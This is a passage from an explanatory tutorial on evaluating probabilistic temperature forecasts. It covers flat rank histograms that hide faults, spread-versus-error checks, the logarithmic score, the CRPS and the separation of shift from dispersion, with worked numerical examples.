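A bias of 1 degree and the understated spread produce the same expected number of cold outcomes, so the two faults can't be told apart using only the days when A was much too warm, however long the record. The warm outcomes are needed too, because a pile-up on one side of the histogram points to a bias, while a pile-up on both sides usually points to too little spread.

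### Wrong centres behind a flat histogram

Hamill also constructed a forecaster whose histogram is almost flat although every forecast is wrong. In the version that Gneiting and colleagues use, a master forecaster assigns each day's forecast to one of three students, chosen at random. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 2 °C, as in A. One student always sets the centre 1 °C too warm and another always sets it 1 °C too cold, an error of half a standard deviation in each case. The third sets the centre correctly but states a standard deviation of 2.6 °C, which is 1.3 times the correct value.

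If z is the number of standard deviations at which a normal distribution reaches the probability p, the share of outcomes at or below position p is

⅓ [Φ(z + ½) + Φ(z − ½) + Φ(1.3z)].

For a perfectly flat histogram, this share would equal p. At p = 10%, z is −1.28, and the three terms are 21.7%, 3.7% and 4.8%, which average 10.1%. The table gives the shares for the rest of the range.

| Student | Lowest tenth of the forecast | Middle eight tenths | Highest tenth |
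|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C too warm | 21.7% | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| 1 °C too cold | 3.7% | 74.5% | 21.7% |
| Too wide | 4.8% | 90.4% | 4.8% |
| All three together | 10.1% | 79.8% | 10.1% |

The two biased students together produce a shallow U, with 12.7% of their outcomes in each end tenth, but the third student's dome-shaped histogram offsets it. Gneiting and colleagues calculated that the pooled share never differs from p by more than 0.0032, which is less than the chance variation even after 10,000 forecasts. Coverage doesn't reveal the fault either, because in their simulation of 10,000 days the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of outcomes and the 50% intervals contained 50.9%.

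Their "unfocused" forecaster has an exactly flat histogram. This forecaster knows the correct normal distribution but mixes it half and half with a copy shifted by one standard deviation. A coin toss decides each day whether the copy is warmer or colder. Every forecast is therefore centred half a standard deviation from the correct centre, and its spread is about 12% too large.

The proof takes a few lines. Measure temperatures in correct standard deviations from the correct mean, and let x be the point where the forecast with the warmer copy reaches cumulative probability p. By the definition of the mixture,

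p = ½ [Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)].

The forecast with the colder copy is the same curve moved one unit colder, so it reaches p at x − 1. The outcome falls below x with probability Φ(x), and below x − 1 with probability Φ(x − 1). Since the two kinds of day are equally common, the share of outcomes at or below position p is the average of these probabilities, which is p. The lowest tenth of the forecast contains 17.4% of outcomes on days with a warmer copy and 2.6% on days with a colder one.

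Gneiting and colleagues found it "disconcerting" that four very different forecasters (the ideal, the climatological, the unfocused and Hamill's) all had essentially flat histograms. They admit that their forecasters are caricatures, but say that biases that depend on the situation are common in practice. The scores tutorial makes Hamill's example more realistic by replacing the three students with three places, where forecasts are too cold for a city, too warm for a hill and too wide for a valley. A weather service that pooled the three places would see a nearly flat histogram and could conclude that its forecasts needed no correction.

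Gneiting and colleagues find the flaws in both of these forecasters with a different check, which compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of all the outcomes. In their simulation the outcomes have a variance of 2, but the averaged distribution has a variance of 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster and about 2.4 for Hamill's. The climatological forecaster still passes, because it forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes every day.

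### Separate histograms for different situations

The direct remedy is to plot a separate histogram for each place instead of pooling the places. The histograms for the city and the hill would slope in opposite directions, and the valley's would be a dome. The scores tutorial gets a similar effect by giving one place ten times the weight of the others. The flat histogram then becomes a slope if that place is the city and a dome if it is the valley.

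Real forecasts are not labelled by the fault they contain, so it is hard to choose how to divide them. One common choice is to group them by their own spread. NOAA's *A better way of using enemble forecasts to generate probability forecasts*, a training slide from the US weather and ocean agency, notes that the histograms of rainfall ensembles change shape significantly with the variability of the members, and recommends separate histograms for high, medium and low variability. *Recipes for Calibration Checks* likewise groups forecasts by their stated uncertainty.

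Grouping days by the forecast centre would expose the unfocused forecaster. In Gneiting and colleagues' set-up, the correct mean varies from day to day around zero with a standard deviation of 1. When the forecast centre is at +1, the correct mean is either +0.5 or +1.5, and +0.5 is more likely because it is closer to the average. The centre is therefore too warm on 73% of such days. In a histogram of those days alone, about 13% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth and 7% in the highest. These percentages are reversed for days with a centre at −1.

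Some users care about calibration only in the region where somebody has to act, such as temperatures high enough for a heat warning. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) warns that a uniform pooled histogram does not guarantee calibration there. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) estimates how the distribution of percentile positions changes with the conditions, so an evaluator can inspect any set of conditions without dividing the forecasts into groups.

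Dividing an ensemble's record into groups can also make a sound ensemble look faulty. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte Carlo ensembles* shows that the groups' histograms need not be flat. Suppose the weather is so unpredictable that the ten members and the outcome are all independent draws from the climate. On days when all ten members are warmer than average, the outcome is still colder than average half the time. It is therefore colder than every member on at least half of these days, whereas a flat histogram would put it there on one day in eleven. This happens because the selection picks out days on which the members were warm by luck. Grouping by place or season does not cause this problem, because luck in drawing the members affects neither, but it still leaves fewer outcomes in each histogram, so chance bumps become larger.

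### Comparing the spread with the average error

Weather centres often use a simpler check alongside the rank histogram, or instead of it. They compare the ensemble's average variance with the average squared error of its mean. If the outcome behaves like one more member, the two should agree apart from a small correction for the number of members, n:

average squared error = (n + 1)/n × average ensemble variance.

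The extra 1/n accounts for the small error in the mean of a finite ensemble. For a sound 50-member ensemble with A's standard deviation of 2 °C, the variance is 4 and the squared error should average 4.08. The squared error of 9 on the day of the 20 °C outcome doesn't contradict this, because the equation applies only to averages. *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* (Rupp, Spaeth and Birner, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison to forecasts several weeks ahead.

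Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, object that centres treat agreement between spread and error, or a flat histogram, as proof of a sound ensemble. The two researchers work at Canada's environment ministry, which runs such a system. They assume that the members are interchangeable with one another and that any faults stay constant over the period. On these assumptions, an ensemble is sound, as far as means, variances and correlations go, only if it meets three conditions:

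- Over many days, the members have the same mean as the outcomes.
- Over many days, the members have the same variance as the outcomes.
- Two members are as strongly correlated with each other as a member is with the outcome.

The variance in the second condition is the climatological variance, which measures how much one member changes from day to day. It is different from the ensemble's spread, which measures how much the members differ on the same day.

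Leaving aside the correction for n, Dirkson and Buehner show that the average variance minus the average squared error has the expected value

−(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔΣ.

Here Δμ is the error in the members' mean and Δσ² is the error in their climatological variance. ΔΣ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the outcome. All three are zero in a sound ensemble, so a lasting mismatch between spread and error proves that something is wrong. Because the terms can cancel, a match is much weaker evidence that the ensemble is sound.

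One study examined this cancellation by simulating 100,000 forecasts from 50-member ensembles. All quantities were normally distributed, and the outcomes had mean 0 and variance 1. In one experiment, the members were 0.3 too low on average and had a climatological variance of 1.09. The bias contributed −0.09 to the difference between spread and error, and the excess variance contributed +0.09, so spread matched error. The rank histogram still revealed the fault through its slope and dome shape.

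In another experiment, the members had no bias but a climatological variance of 4. The covariance was 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the outcome. The excess variance of 3 was twice the excess covariance of 1.5, so spread matched error again, and this time the rank histogram was also flat.

The forecasts were nevertheless poor on any day when they predicted unusual weather. These parameters imply that the outcome is typically only 0.55 times as far from normal as the centre of the ensemble. If a very large ensemble is centred 2 units above normal, the outcome will average 1.1 units above normal, and 19 times out of 20 it will lie between about the 8% and 22% positions. If the centre is 2 units below normal, the outcome will lie between about 78% and 92%. On such days the outcome therefore usually falls inside the range but off centre, and the forecast can be used to predict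 on which side. Pooling the days hides this pattern because the low positions come from warm forecasts, the high ones from cold forecasts, and the middle ones from forecasts of near-normal weather.

Dirkson and Buehner also ran the opposite case, with a climatological variance of 0.6. Spread again matched error and the histogram was again flat, but the outcomes were consistently more extreme than the forecasts. They then varied the members' climatological standard deviation from a quarter of the correct value to four times it, and found a continuous range of faulty ensembles that would pass both checks. The match between spread and error follows from the algebra for any distributions, but the flat histogram depends on the assumption that the distributions are normal.

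The researchers found the same pattern in their own ministry's 20-member ensemble. They looked at five-day forecasts of temperature at a height of about 750 metres, between 12 July and 12 September. In the south-eastern United States, the forecasts varied too much from day to day, yet spread matched error and the histogram was about flat once the researchers had removed the average bias. The forecasts still gave too high a probability to the hottest 5% of temperatures. This is evidence that the problem can occur in practice, but it covers only one system and one summer, so it doesn't show that the problem is common. The researchers also compared the forecasts with the ministry's own analysis of the weather rather than with independent measurements.

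Misreading these checks can make forecasts worse. In a case that Dirkson and Buehner take from earlier work, the members vary twice as much as the outcomes from day to day, and the correlations are correct at 0.9. The histogram is U-shaped because the ensemble variance is 0.4 while the average squared error is about 1.0. The proper correction is to halve every member's distance from normal, which reduces the variance to 0.1 and the squared error to about 0.1, and flattens the histogram. A forecaster who sees the U shape would naturally widen the spread instead. Adding random noise to the members raises the variance to 1.0 and also flattens the histogram, but does not reduce the error.

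Experts disagree about whether to call the original ensemble underdispersive. The meteorologist Daniel Wilks did, meaning that its spread was too small, and Marzban and colleagues accept his argument that rank histograms measure an ensemble's spread correctly. Dirkson and Buehner reject the label because the proper correction makes the spread even smaller. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the spread is too small for the errors that the uncorrected centres make but too large for the errors that would remain after correction. Dirkson and Buehner's description is more useful for deciding how to improve the forecasts.

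They propose replacing the comparison of spread with error by three separate statistics, one for each condition, so that faults cannot cancel. Forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts illustrate why the correlation condition should be checked separately. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) examines the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that strongly affects European winters. It uses a ratio that is 1 when an ensemble predicts the real atmosphere as well as it predicts its own members. For winter averages over days 16 to 45, the ratio was about 1.5, so the ensemble predicted the real atmosphere better than it predicted its own members. In a lower-resolution version of the model with fewer members, tested on 3,120 start dates from 1959 to 2023, the ratio for daily values was about 1.

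## The logarithmic score: judging only the probability given to what happened

Coverage checks and histograms can pass a faulty forecaster because errors on different days can cancel once the evaluator pools them. A proper scoring rule instead penalises each forecast separately, and the evaluator compares the average penalties of rival forecasters. The logarithmic score takes its penalty from a single number, the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome:

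S(P, y) = −ln p(y),

where P is the forecast distribution, p is its density and y is the outcome. A density is a probability per unit, here per degree. A's density at 20 °C is 0.065, so A gave a probability of about 0.65% to a temperature that rounds to 20.0 °C. B gave it 1.08% and C 0.44%. The scores are 2.74 for A, 2.23 for B and 3.13 for C, so B did best and C worst.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the score in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, to encourage accurate probability estimates. The lecture appeared in print in 1952 and again in Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. According to Bröcker and Smith (2006), *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, Good also proposed tying the UK Met Office's budget to its score.

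### Surprise in bits and a bettor's wealth

Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, interpret the score as the length of a message. Two people have the same forecast, and one learns the outcome and sends it to the other in a code they agreed on beforehand. If they believe the forecast, the most efficient code uses short messages for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes. An outcome with probability f needs −log₂ f bits, which is the logarithmic score divided by ln 2 (about 0.693). Sending "20.0 °C" takes 7.3 bits with a code based on A, 6.5 with B and 7.8 with C.

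A thermometer that reads to a hundredth of a degree would lengthen all three messages by the same amount. Changing the units to degrees Fahrenheit raises each of the three scores by 0.59, so the differences between them stay the same. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proves that any smooth one-to-one transformation preserves these differences, such as forecasting the cube of the wind speed instead of the speed. A score of 2.74 therefore means little without another to compare it with. A difference of one bit means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did.

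The same difference also measures betting returns. Suppose a bettor spreads all their wealth over the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities, and a bookmaker sets fair odds from a different forecast. If the bettor gave the actual outcome probability f and the bookmaker gave it g, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by f/g. At odds based on A, a bettor using B would have ended the day with 1.67 times their original stake, and one using C would have lost about a third of it. The logarithm of the multiplier is the difference between the two scores, so over many days the bettor makes money if their average score is lower than the bookmaker's.

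This strategy is known as Kelly betting, after a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. It is risky for anyone who overestimates their advantage, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) warns, and many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of what it prescribes.

Roulston and Smith applied both interpretations to almost two years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature at London's Heathrow airport would be above or below average for the time of year. Without a forecast, answering that question takes one bit. With a 51-member ensemble, the average score was about 0.63 bits up to three days ahead. This is 0.37 bits less than one, so a bettor offered even odds would have gained about 29% per bet, since 2 to the power 0.37 is 1.29. By day 9 the average score had reached one bit and the advantage was gone. Hagedorn and Smith (2009) later developed this approach into "Weather Roulette", which expresses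 a forecast's skill as a daily interest rate for people who find bits unintuitive.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) extends the betting contest to forecasts that change over time, such as election forecasts. Models bet against each other at every update, so the evaluator does not have to wait for the final outcome. In simulations, bankroll growth generally distinguished a correct model from an incorrect one better than the average logarithmic or Brier score did.

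### Why it is proper, and why there is no other like it

Suppose the outcome comes from a distribution Q with density q. A forecaster who states P instead of Q raises the expected penalty by

S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q) = ∫ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)] dy.

The logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, and equals it only when x = 1. Setting x = p/q shows that the integral is at least ∫ (q − p) dy, which is zero because both densities integrate to 1. The integral equals zero only if P and Q are the same distribution, so the score is strictly proper. This integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

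If the evaluator rewarded forecasters for the density at the outcome rather than its logarithm, they could improve their expected score by overstating their confidence. Bröcker and Smith show that this "naive linear score" is not proper. A forecaster who believes A and states A expects a density of 0.141 at the outcome. Keeping the centre but stating a standard deviation of 0.5 °C instead of 2 °C raises the expected density to 0.194. Under the logarithmic score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 2.11 to 8.23.

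For continuous quantities, the logarithmic score is the only smooth proper score that depends only on the density at the outcome, apart from changes of scale and added constants. The result comes from Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979). Suppose the penalty is s(p(y)) for some smooth function s, and a forecaster who believes Q moves a small amount of probability from one value to another before reporting it. If reporting Q unchanged minimises the expected penalty, this small change must leave that penalty the same to a first approximation. That requires q × s′(q) to be equal at every value, where q is the density under Q and s′ is the slope of s. The slope must then be a constant divided by q, so s must be logarithmic. A short proof by Waghmare and Ziegel arrives at the same condition.

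*In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) proves the result without the smoothness condition for forecasts over three or more categories. With only two categories, the probability given to what happened determines the other probability, so the Brier score also depends on that number alone. For continuous outcomes, *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) gives further proper scores that also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome.

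The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the outcome, so very different forecasts can score the same. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, give the example of a football match in which a team scores two goals. Two forecasters both gave that result a probability of 35%, but one put most of the remaining probability on nearby results and the other put much of it on distant ones. Their logarithmic scores are equal, and experts disagree about whether they should be.

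### A charge for spread and a charge for the miss

For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ and an outcome z standard deviations from the centre, the score is

S = ½ ln(2π) + ln σ + z²/2.

The first term is 0.92 for every normal forecast. The second penalises spread, but it is negative when the standard deviation is below 1 °C. The third penalises the distance between the outcome and the forecast's centre, measured in the forecast's standard deviations.

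| Forecast | Constant | Charge for spread, ln σ | Charge for the miss, z²/2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.13 | 2.74 |
| B | 0.92 | −0.69 | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| C | 0.92 | −0.92 | 3.13 | 3.13 |

B beats A even though the outcome lies outside B's 90% interval and inside A's. B's miss term is 0.88 higher than A's, but its spread term is 1.39 lower. C's standard deviation is only 0.1 °C smaller than B's, which lowers the spread term by 0.22 but raises the miss term by 1.13, enough to put C behind A. As a forecast narrows, the spread term falls slowly, while the miss term rises with the inverse square of σ. A forecast centred at 21 °C would have beaten A with any standard deviation from 0.44 to 6 °C. With a standard deviation of 0.01 °C, its logarithmic score would have been almost 5,000, although it would have tied with B under the squared error.

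The split also gives each forecaster's expected score. If the stated distribution is right, z² averages 1, so the miss term, z²/2, averages ½. The expected scores are then 2.11 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.50 for C. The actual scores were higher by 0.63, 1.50 and 2.63 respectively. B's forecaster therefore has more reason than A's to worry about the stated spread, even though B was the better forecast that day.

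Over many forecasts, the average score should match the average the forecasters expected, but Roulston and Smith note that climatological forecasts also pass this test.

### What a displaced centre costs

Suppose the centre is fixed and only the spread can change. For a miss of d degrees, the part of the score that depends on σ is

ln σ + d²/(2σ²).

Its slope, 1/σ − d²/σ³, is zero when σ = d, so the best standard deviation for a single miss equals the size of the miss. Here that is 3 °C for A and 1 °C for B and C, which would have put 20 °C at the 16% position in each forecast. A would then have scored 2.52, and B and C 1.42. Even with its best spread, A would have scored worse than B did as issued, so A's problem on this occasion was mainly its centre.

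Nobody can fit the spread to a miss that has not happened yet. But a forecaster may know from past records that the centres are usually off by a bias b, without knowing how to correct them. If the outcomes have standard deviation s around their own mean, their average squared distance from the forecast centre is s² + b². This takes the place of d² in the formula, so the best spread is

σ = √(s² + b²),

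as Roulston and Smith derive. The next table shows what this means for forecasts with a warm bias when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 °C.

| Bias | Expected score with a stated spread of 2 °C | Best spread | Expected score with the best spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 2.11 | 2.00 °C | 2.11 |
| 1 °C | 2.24 | 2.24 °C | 2.22 |
| 2 °C | 2.61 | 2.83 °C | 2.46 |
| 3 °C | 3.24 | 3.61 °C | 2.70 |

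A forecaster who cannot fix a bias can thus improve the expected score by widening the distribution to account for it. With a bias of 1 degree the gain is trivial, but with 3 degrees it recovers almost half of the loss. Removing the bias is always better, because it brings the expected score back to 2.11.

This incentive can produce forecasts that pass a coverage check. When the bias equals the outcomes' standard deviation, the spread with the best average score is √2, or about 1.41, times the correct one. In the earlier example with the same bias, a spread 1.39 times the correct one gave exactly 90% coverage, so the hit rate did not show that anything was wrong. The logarithmic score of forecasts like these is worse, averaging 0.35 more than that of the same forecasts with corrected centres and spreads. An evaluator can see this difference only by comparing them with the corrected version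 or a better rival.

The logarithmic score penalises a spread that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same factor. When the centre is correct, doubling the spread adds 0.32 to the expected score, while halving it adds 0.81. Bosse and colleagues argue that whether such a harsh penalty for overconfidence is desirable depends on the setting. For forecasts of the need for hospital beds, for example, they think the logarithmic score may be a prudent choice because too much caution may be preferable to too much confidence.

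### Near-zero densities and the shape of the tails

The penalty for a miss has no upper limit. If a forecast gives zero density to a value that then occurs, its score is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average over any record that includes that forecast. Bröcker and Smith conclude that anyone who must evaluate such forecasts needs another score.

Roulston and Smith would rather change the forecasts. They argue for replacing zero probabilities with small ones, in line with "Cromwell's rule", named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". At Heathrow they added a fictitious 52nd member to the ensemble and split it equally between "above average" and "below average". When all 51 real members were above average, the forecast still gave "below average" a probability of 0.5/52, or about 1%. The penalty for a wrong forecast was then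 6.7 bits instead of infinite.

Small but positive densities cause a milder form of the same problem, because the score then depends on the shape of the distribution's tails. Suppose B's forecaster had kept the same centre and standard deviation but replaced the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one (Student's t with four degrees of freedom).

| Outcome | Score of B as a normal distribution | Score of B with heavier tails |
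|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| 20 °C | 2.23 | 2.69 |
| 19 °C | 8.23 | 5.43 |
| 18 °C | 18.23 | 7.30 |

At 20 °C the heavier tails make the score slightly worse, but at 18 °C they improve it by almost 11 points. Few forecasters have enough past errors to know which shape is right that far from the centre. A single day at 18 °C can also decide a long comparison. A would have scored 4.74 that day, 13.5 less than the normal version of B. If A's forecast stayed centred on 23 °C, B would need more than seven days with outcomes exactly at its own centre of 21 °C to make up the difference.

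Forecasters can limit large penalties by mixing in a little of the historical distribution. Suppose that temperatures on this date are roughly normal with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, and B's forecaster gives this distribution a weight of 5%. The penalty at 18 °C falls from 18.2 to 5.6. The mixture's penalty is never more than 0.05 above that of B alone, because the mixture keeps at least 95% of B's density everywhere.

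Measurement errors also matter when forecasts are narrow. If the forecast is for the true temperature but the thermometer has random errors, Bröcker and Smith recommend adding those errors to the forecast before scoring it. With errors of standard deviation 0.3 °C, C's standard deviation grows from 0.4 to 0.5 °C, because variances add. C then scores 2.23, B improves from 2.23 to 1.85, and A barely changes, at 2.72, so C moves ahead of A. Ranking A ahead of C at noon therefore assumes that the thermometer was accurate to well within 0.3 °C.

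### Ensembles and lists of quantiles

An ensemble is a set of separate values and has no density, so the evaluator has to construct one. Roulston and Smith describe a simple method that uses the ranks. With N members there are N + 1 gaps, counting the two outer ones, and each gets a probability of 1/(N + 1), spread evenly across it. If the outcome falls in a gap of width Δ, the score in bits is

log₂(N + 1) + log₂ Δ.

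The outer gaps have no natural end, so the evaluator must assume a lowest and a highest possible value. Doubling the assumed distance below the lowest member adds one bit to the score of every outcome that falls there. For a sound ten-member ensemble, two outcomes in eleven fall in the outer gaps, and their scores depend on these arbitrary limits.

Kernel density estimation avoids the assumed limits by replacing each member with a smooth bump and averaging the bumps. The `scoringutils` software of Bosse and colleagues, written mainly for epidemic forecasts, uses this method. The width of the bumps is difficult to choose. If the outcome is 1 °C colder than the coldest of 50 members, and the other members are too far away to matter, normal bumps with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C give a score of 6.1, and bumps half as wide give 11.4. Bosse and colleagues caution that scores estimated from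 a small sample, particularly logarithmic scores, can be far from the exact ones. Their software does not compute the logarithmic score for samples of whole numbers, such as counts of deaths, because smoothing may be inappropriate there.

If the ensemble's mean m and standard deviation σ are reliable, the evaluator can use the Dawid–Sebastiani score instead:

2 ln σ + (y − m)²/σ².

This score is twice the sum of the two penalties in the normal formula, so it ranks A, B and C in the same order, and it requires no density estimate. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it remains proper when the forecasts are not normal. However, it gives forecasts with the same mean and standard deviation the same score, so it is not strictly proper in general.

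A list of quantiles leaves even more of the density unspecified. Teams submitting to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub gave 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. An outcome below the 1% quantile could have almost any density, depending on how the evaluator extends the tail. Bosse and colleagues therefore score such forecasts with the weighted interval score, which uses only the quantiles.

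## Scores that measure distance: the CRPS and interval scores

The logarithmic score gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the interval score are both proper, and they measure how far the forecast was from the outcome in the forecast's units, here degrees. Waghmare and Ziegel call the CRPS the most popular score in meteorology for quantities such as temperature, and credit it to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler.

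### Two definitions of the CRPS

The first definition compares two curves. One is the forecast's cumulative distribution function F, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The other jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y, as the curve of a forecaster who knew the outcome in advance would. The CRPS is the squared gap between the curves, summed over all values:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise.

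At each value x, the squared gap is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will the temperature be at most x?" The table gives each forecast's probability of "yes", followed by the penalty.

| Question | Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 19 °C? | No | 2%, 0.00 | 0%, 0.00 | 0%, 0.00 |
| At most 20.5 °C? | Yes | 11%, 0.80 | 16%, 0.71 | 11%, 0.80 |
| At most 22 °C? | Yes | 31%, 0.48 | 98%, 0.00 | 99%, 0.00 |
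| At most 24 °C? | Yes | 69%, 0.10 | 100%, 0.00 | 100%, 0.00 |

B and C get large penalties only for thresholds between 20 and about 21 °C, while A gets them up to about 25 °C. The CRPS adds up the penalties for every possible threshold. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, stating the true distribution gives the best expected score at every threshold, so the CRPS is strictly proper too.

The second definition uses two independent random draws from the forecast, X and X′:

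CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. On its own it would reward false confidence, because a forecaster could minimise it by putting all the probability on the median. The second term offsets this by giving credit for the spread.

To see that the definitions agree, let H be the function that steps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. A value x lies between a draw and the outcome with probability F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H, and between two draws with probability 2F(1 − F). Integrating these probabilities over x gives the average distance in each case. Subtracting half the second probability from the first leaves F² − 2FH + H, which equals (F − H)² because H is always 0 or 1.

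The second definition makes the score easy to compute for an ensemble, without estimating a density or choosing the width of a smoothing bump. Suppose three members predict 22, 23 and 25 °C and the outcome is 20 °C. Their average distance from the outcome is 3.33 degrees. Two members drawn at random, with repeats allowed, are on average 1.33 degrees apart, and half of that is 0.67. The CRPS is the difference, 2.67 degrees.

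If a forecaster states a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the score also works for partly discrete distributions. A rainfall forecast with a 60% chance of exactly 0 mm is one example.

### The scores of A, B and C

For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ and an outcome z standard deviations from the centre, the integral has an exact solution:

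CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density. The scores are 1.99 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.78 for C, and the table shows how they are calculated from the two average distances.

| Forecast | Average distance from a draw to 20 °C | Half the average distance between two draws | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.117 | 1.128 | 1.989 |
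| B | 1.008 | 0.282 | 0.726 |
| C | 1.002 | 0.226 | 0.776 |

A comes last, although A's was the only 90% interval that contained the outcome. A typical draw from A is about 3 degrees from 20 °C, and the credit for A's wide spread offsets only about a third of that distance. C beats A despite giving 20 °C a lower density.

The middle column also gives the score each forecaster should expect if the stated distribution is right, because the outcome is then another draw from it. A's score was 1.8 times its expected score, B's 2.6 times and C's 3.4 times. As with the logarithmic score, C's forecaster has the most reason to doubt the stated distribution, although C scored much better than A on this outcome.

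The percentile position determines how quickly the CRPS changes with the outcome. If the position, written as a fraction, is p, moving the outcome slightly further from the centre adds |1 − 2p| degrees to the score per degree moved. This rate is zero at the centre and never exceeds 1. It is 0.87 for A at 20 °C, 0.95 for B and 0.99 for C.

Because of this limit, the CRPS is much less sensitive than the logarithmic score to the shape of the tails. In the earlier example, where the outcome was 18 °C, giving B heavier tails improved its logarithmic score by almost 11 points but changed its CRPS only from 2.72 to 2.74. Even a forecast that gave the outcome no probability gets a finite CRPS. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, say that the CRPS may seem lenient where a badly misguided forecast would have serious consequences.

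### The best spread for a given miss

Suppose again that the centre is fixed and only the spread can change. The slope of the normal formula with respect to σ is 2φ(z) − 1/√π. It is zero when z² = ln 2, so for a miss of d degrees the best standard deviation is

σ = d/√(ln 2) ≈ 1.2d.

Camporeale and Carè (2020), in *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models*, derive this result and compare it with the logarithmic score, for which the best standard deviation is d. At the standard deviation that is best for the CRPS, the CRPS is about 0.595d. A would have scored 1.78 with a standard deviation of 3.6 °C, and B and C would have scored 0.59 with 1.2 °C. Even with this change, A would have scored worse than B and C did as issued.

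The next table shows both scores for a forecast centred on 21 °C when the outcome is 20 °C.

| Standard deviation | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 0.94 | 48.62 |
| 0.5 °C (B) | 0.73 | 2.23 |
| 1 °C | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| 1.2 °C | 0.59 | 1.45 |
| 2 °C | 0.66 | 1.74 |
| 4 °C | 1.03 | 2.34 |

The CRPS changes little over a wide range of spreads. A forecast centred on 21 °C with any standard deviation up to 8.3 °C, including zero (the single number 21 °C), would have scored better than A.

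Over many forecasts, the CRPS penalises the wrong spread, but only mildly. If A's stated distribution is right, its expected score is 1.13. Doubling the stated standard deviation raises the expected score to 1.31, and halving it raises the score to 1.22. Doubling therefore adds twice as much to the score as halving, whereas the logarithmic score penalises understating the spread more than overstating it. Bosse and colleagues describe the CRPS as rather lenient towards both errors.

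The CRPS also gives a forecaster with a biased centre little reason to widen the distribution. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 °C and every forecast is centred 2 °C too warm. With a stated standard deviation of 2 °C, the average CRPS is 1.67. Widening to the best value, 2.95 °C, lowers the average only to 1.62, whereas removing the bias would lower it to 1.13. Widening thus recovers a tenth of the loss caused by the bias, compared with almost a third under the logarithmic score.

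Choosing these best spreads would not make the forecasts calibrated. If a forecaster could match each day's spread to that day's miss, every outcome would fall at about the 20% or the 80% position. Camporeale and Carè considered this problem because they wanted to add a spread to models that output only a single number. They chose the CRPS over the logarithmic score partly because it treats overconfidence and underconfidence more evenly, but they combined it with a separate measure of calibration.

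### Separating a displaced centre from a wrong spread

A large CRPS does not reveal whether a forecaster's centres or spreads are at fault. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, developed a way to separate the two. It starts from the *Cramér distance* between two distributions F and G,

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

This is how much the expected CRPS rises if a forecaster states F when the truth is G. It has the same role for the CRPS as the Kullback–Leibler divergence has for the logarithmic score.

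The method is easiest to follow with a simpler distance, the area validation metric, which adds up the gaps between the two curves without squaring them. In the earlier example, the right forecast was centred on 21.56 °C with a standard deviation of 1.44 °C. The errors in A as issued offset each other, so its 90% intervals still contained 90% of outcomes.

A's 90% interval runs from 19.7 to 26.3 °C and the correct one from 19.2 to 23.9 °C. A's lower end is 0.52 degrees too warm and its upper end 2.36 degrees too warm, a total of 2.88. The method assigns 1.84 degrees to dispersion, because A's interval is that much wider, and the other 1.04 to an upward shift. The shift component is twice the distance the narrower interval must move to fit inside the wider one. If one interval already lies inside the other, the whole difference counts as dispersion.

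Repeating this at every level from 0 to 100%, averaging the results and halving that average gives the area validation metric. In the example it is 1.44, of which 0.99 is shift and 0.45 is dispersion.

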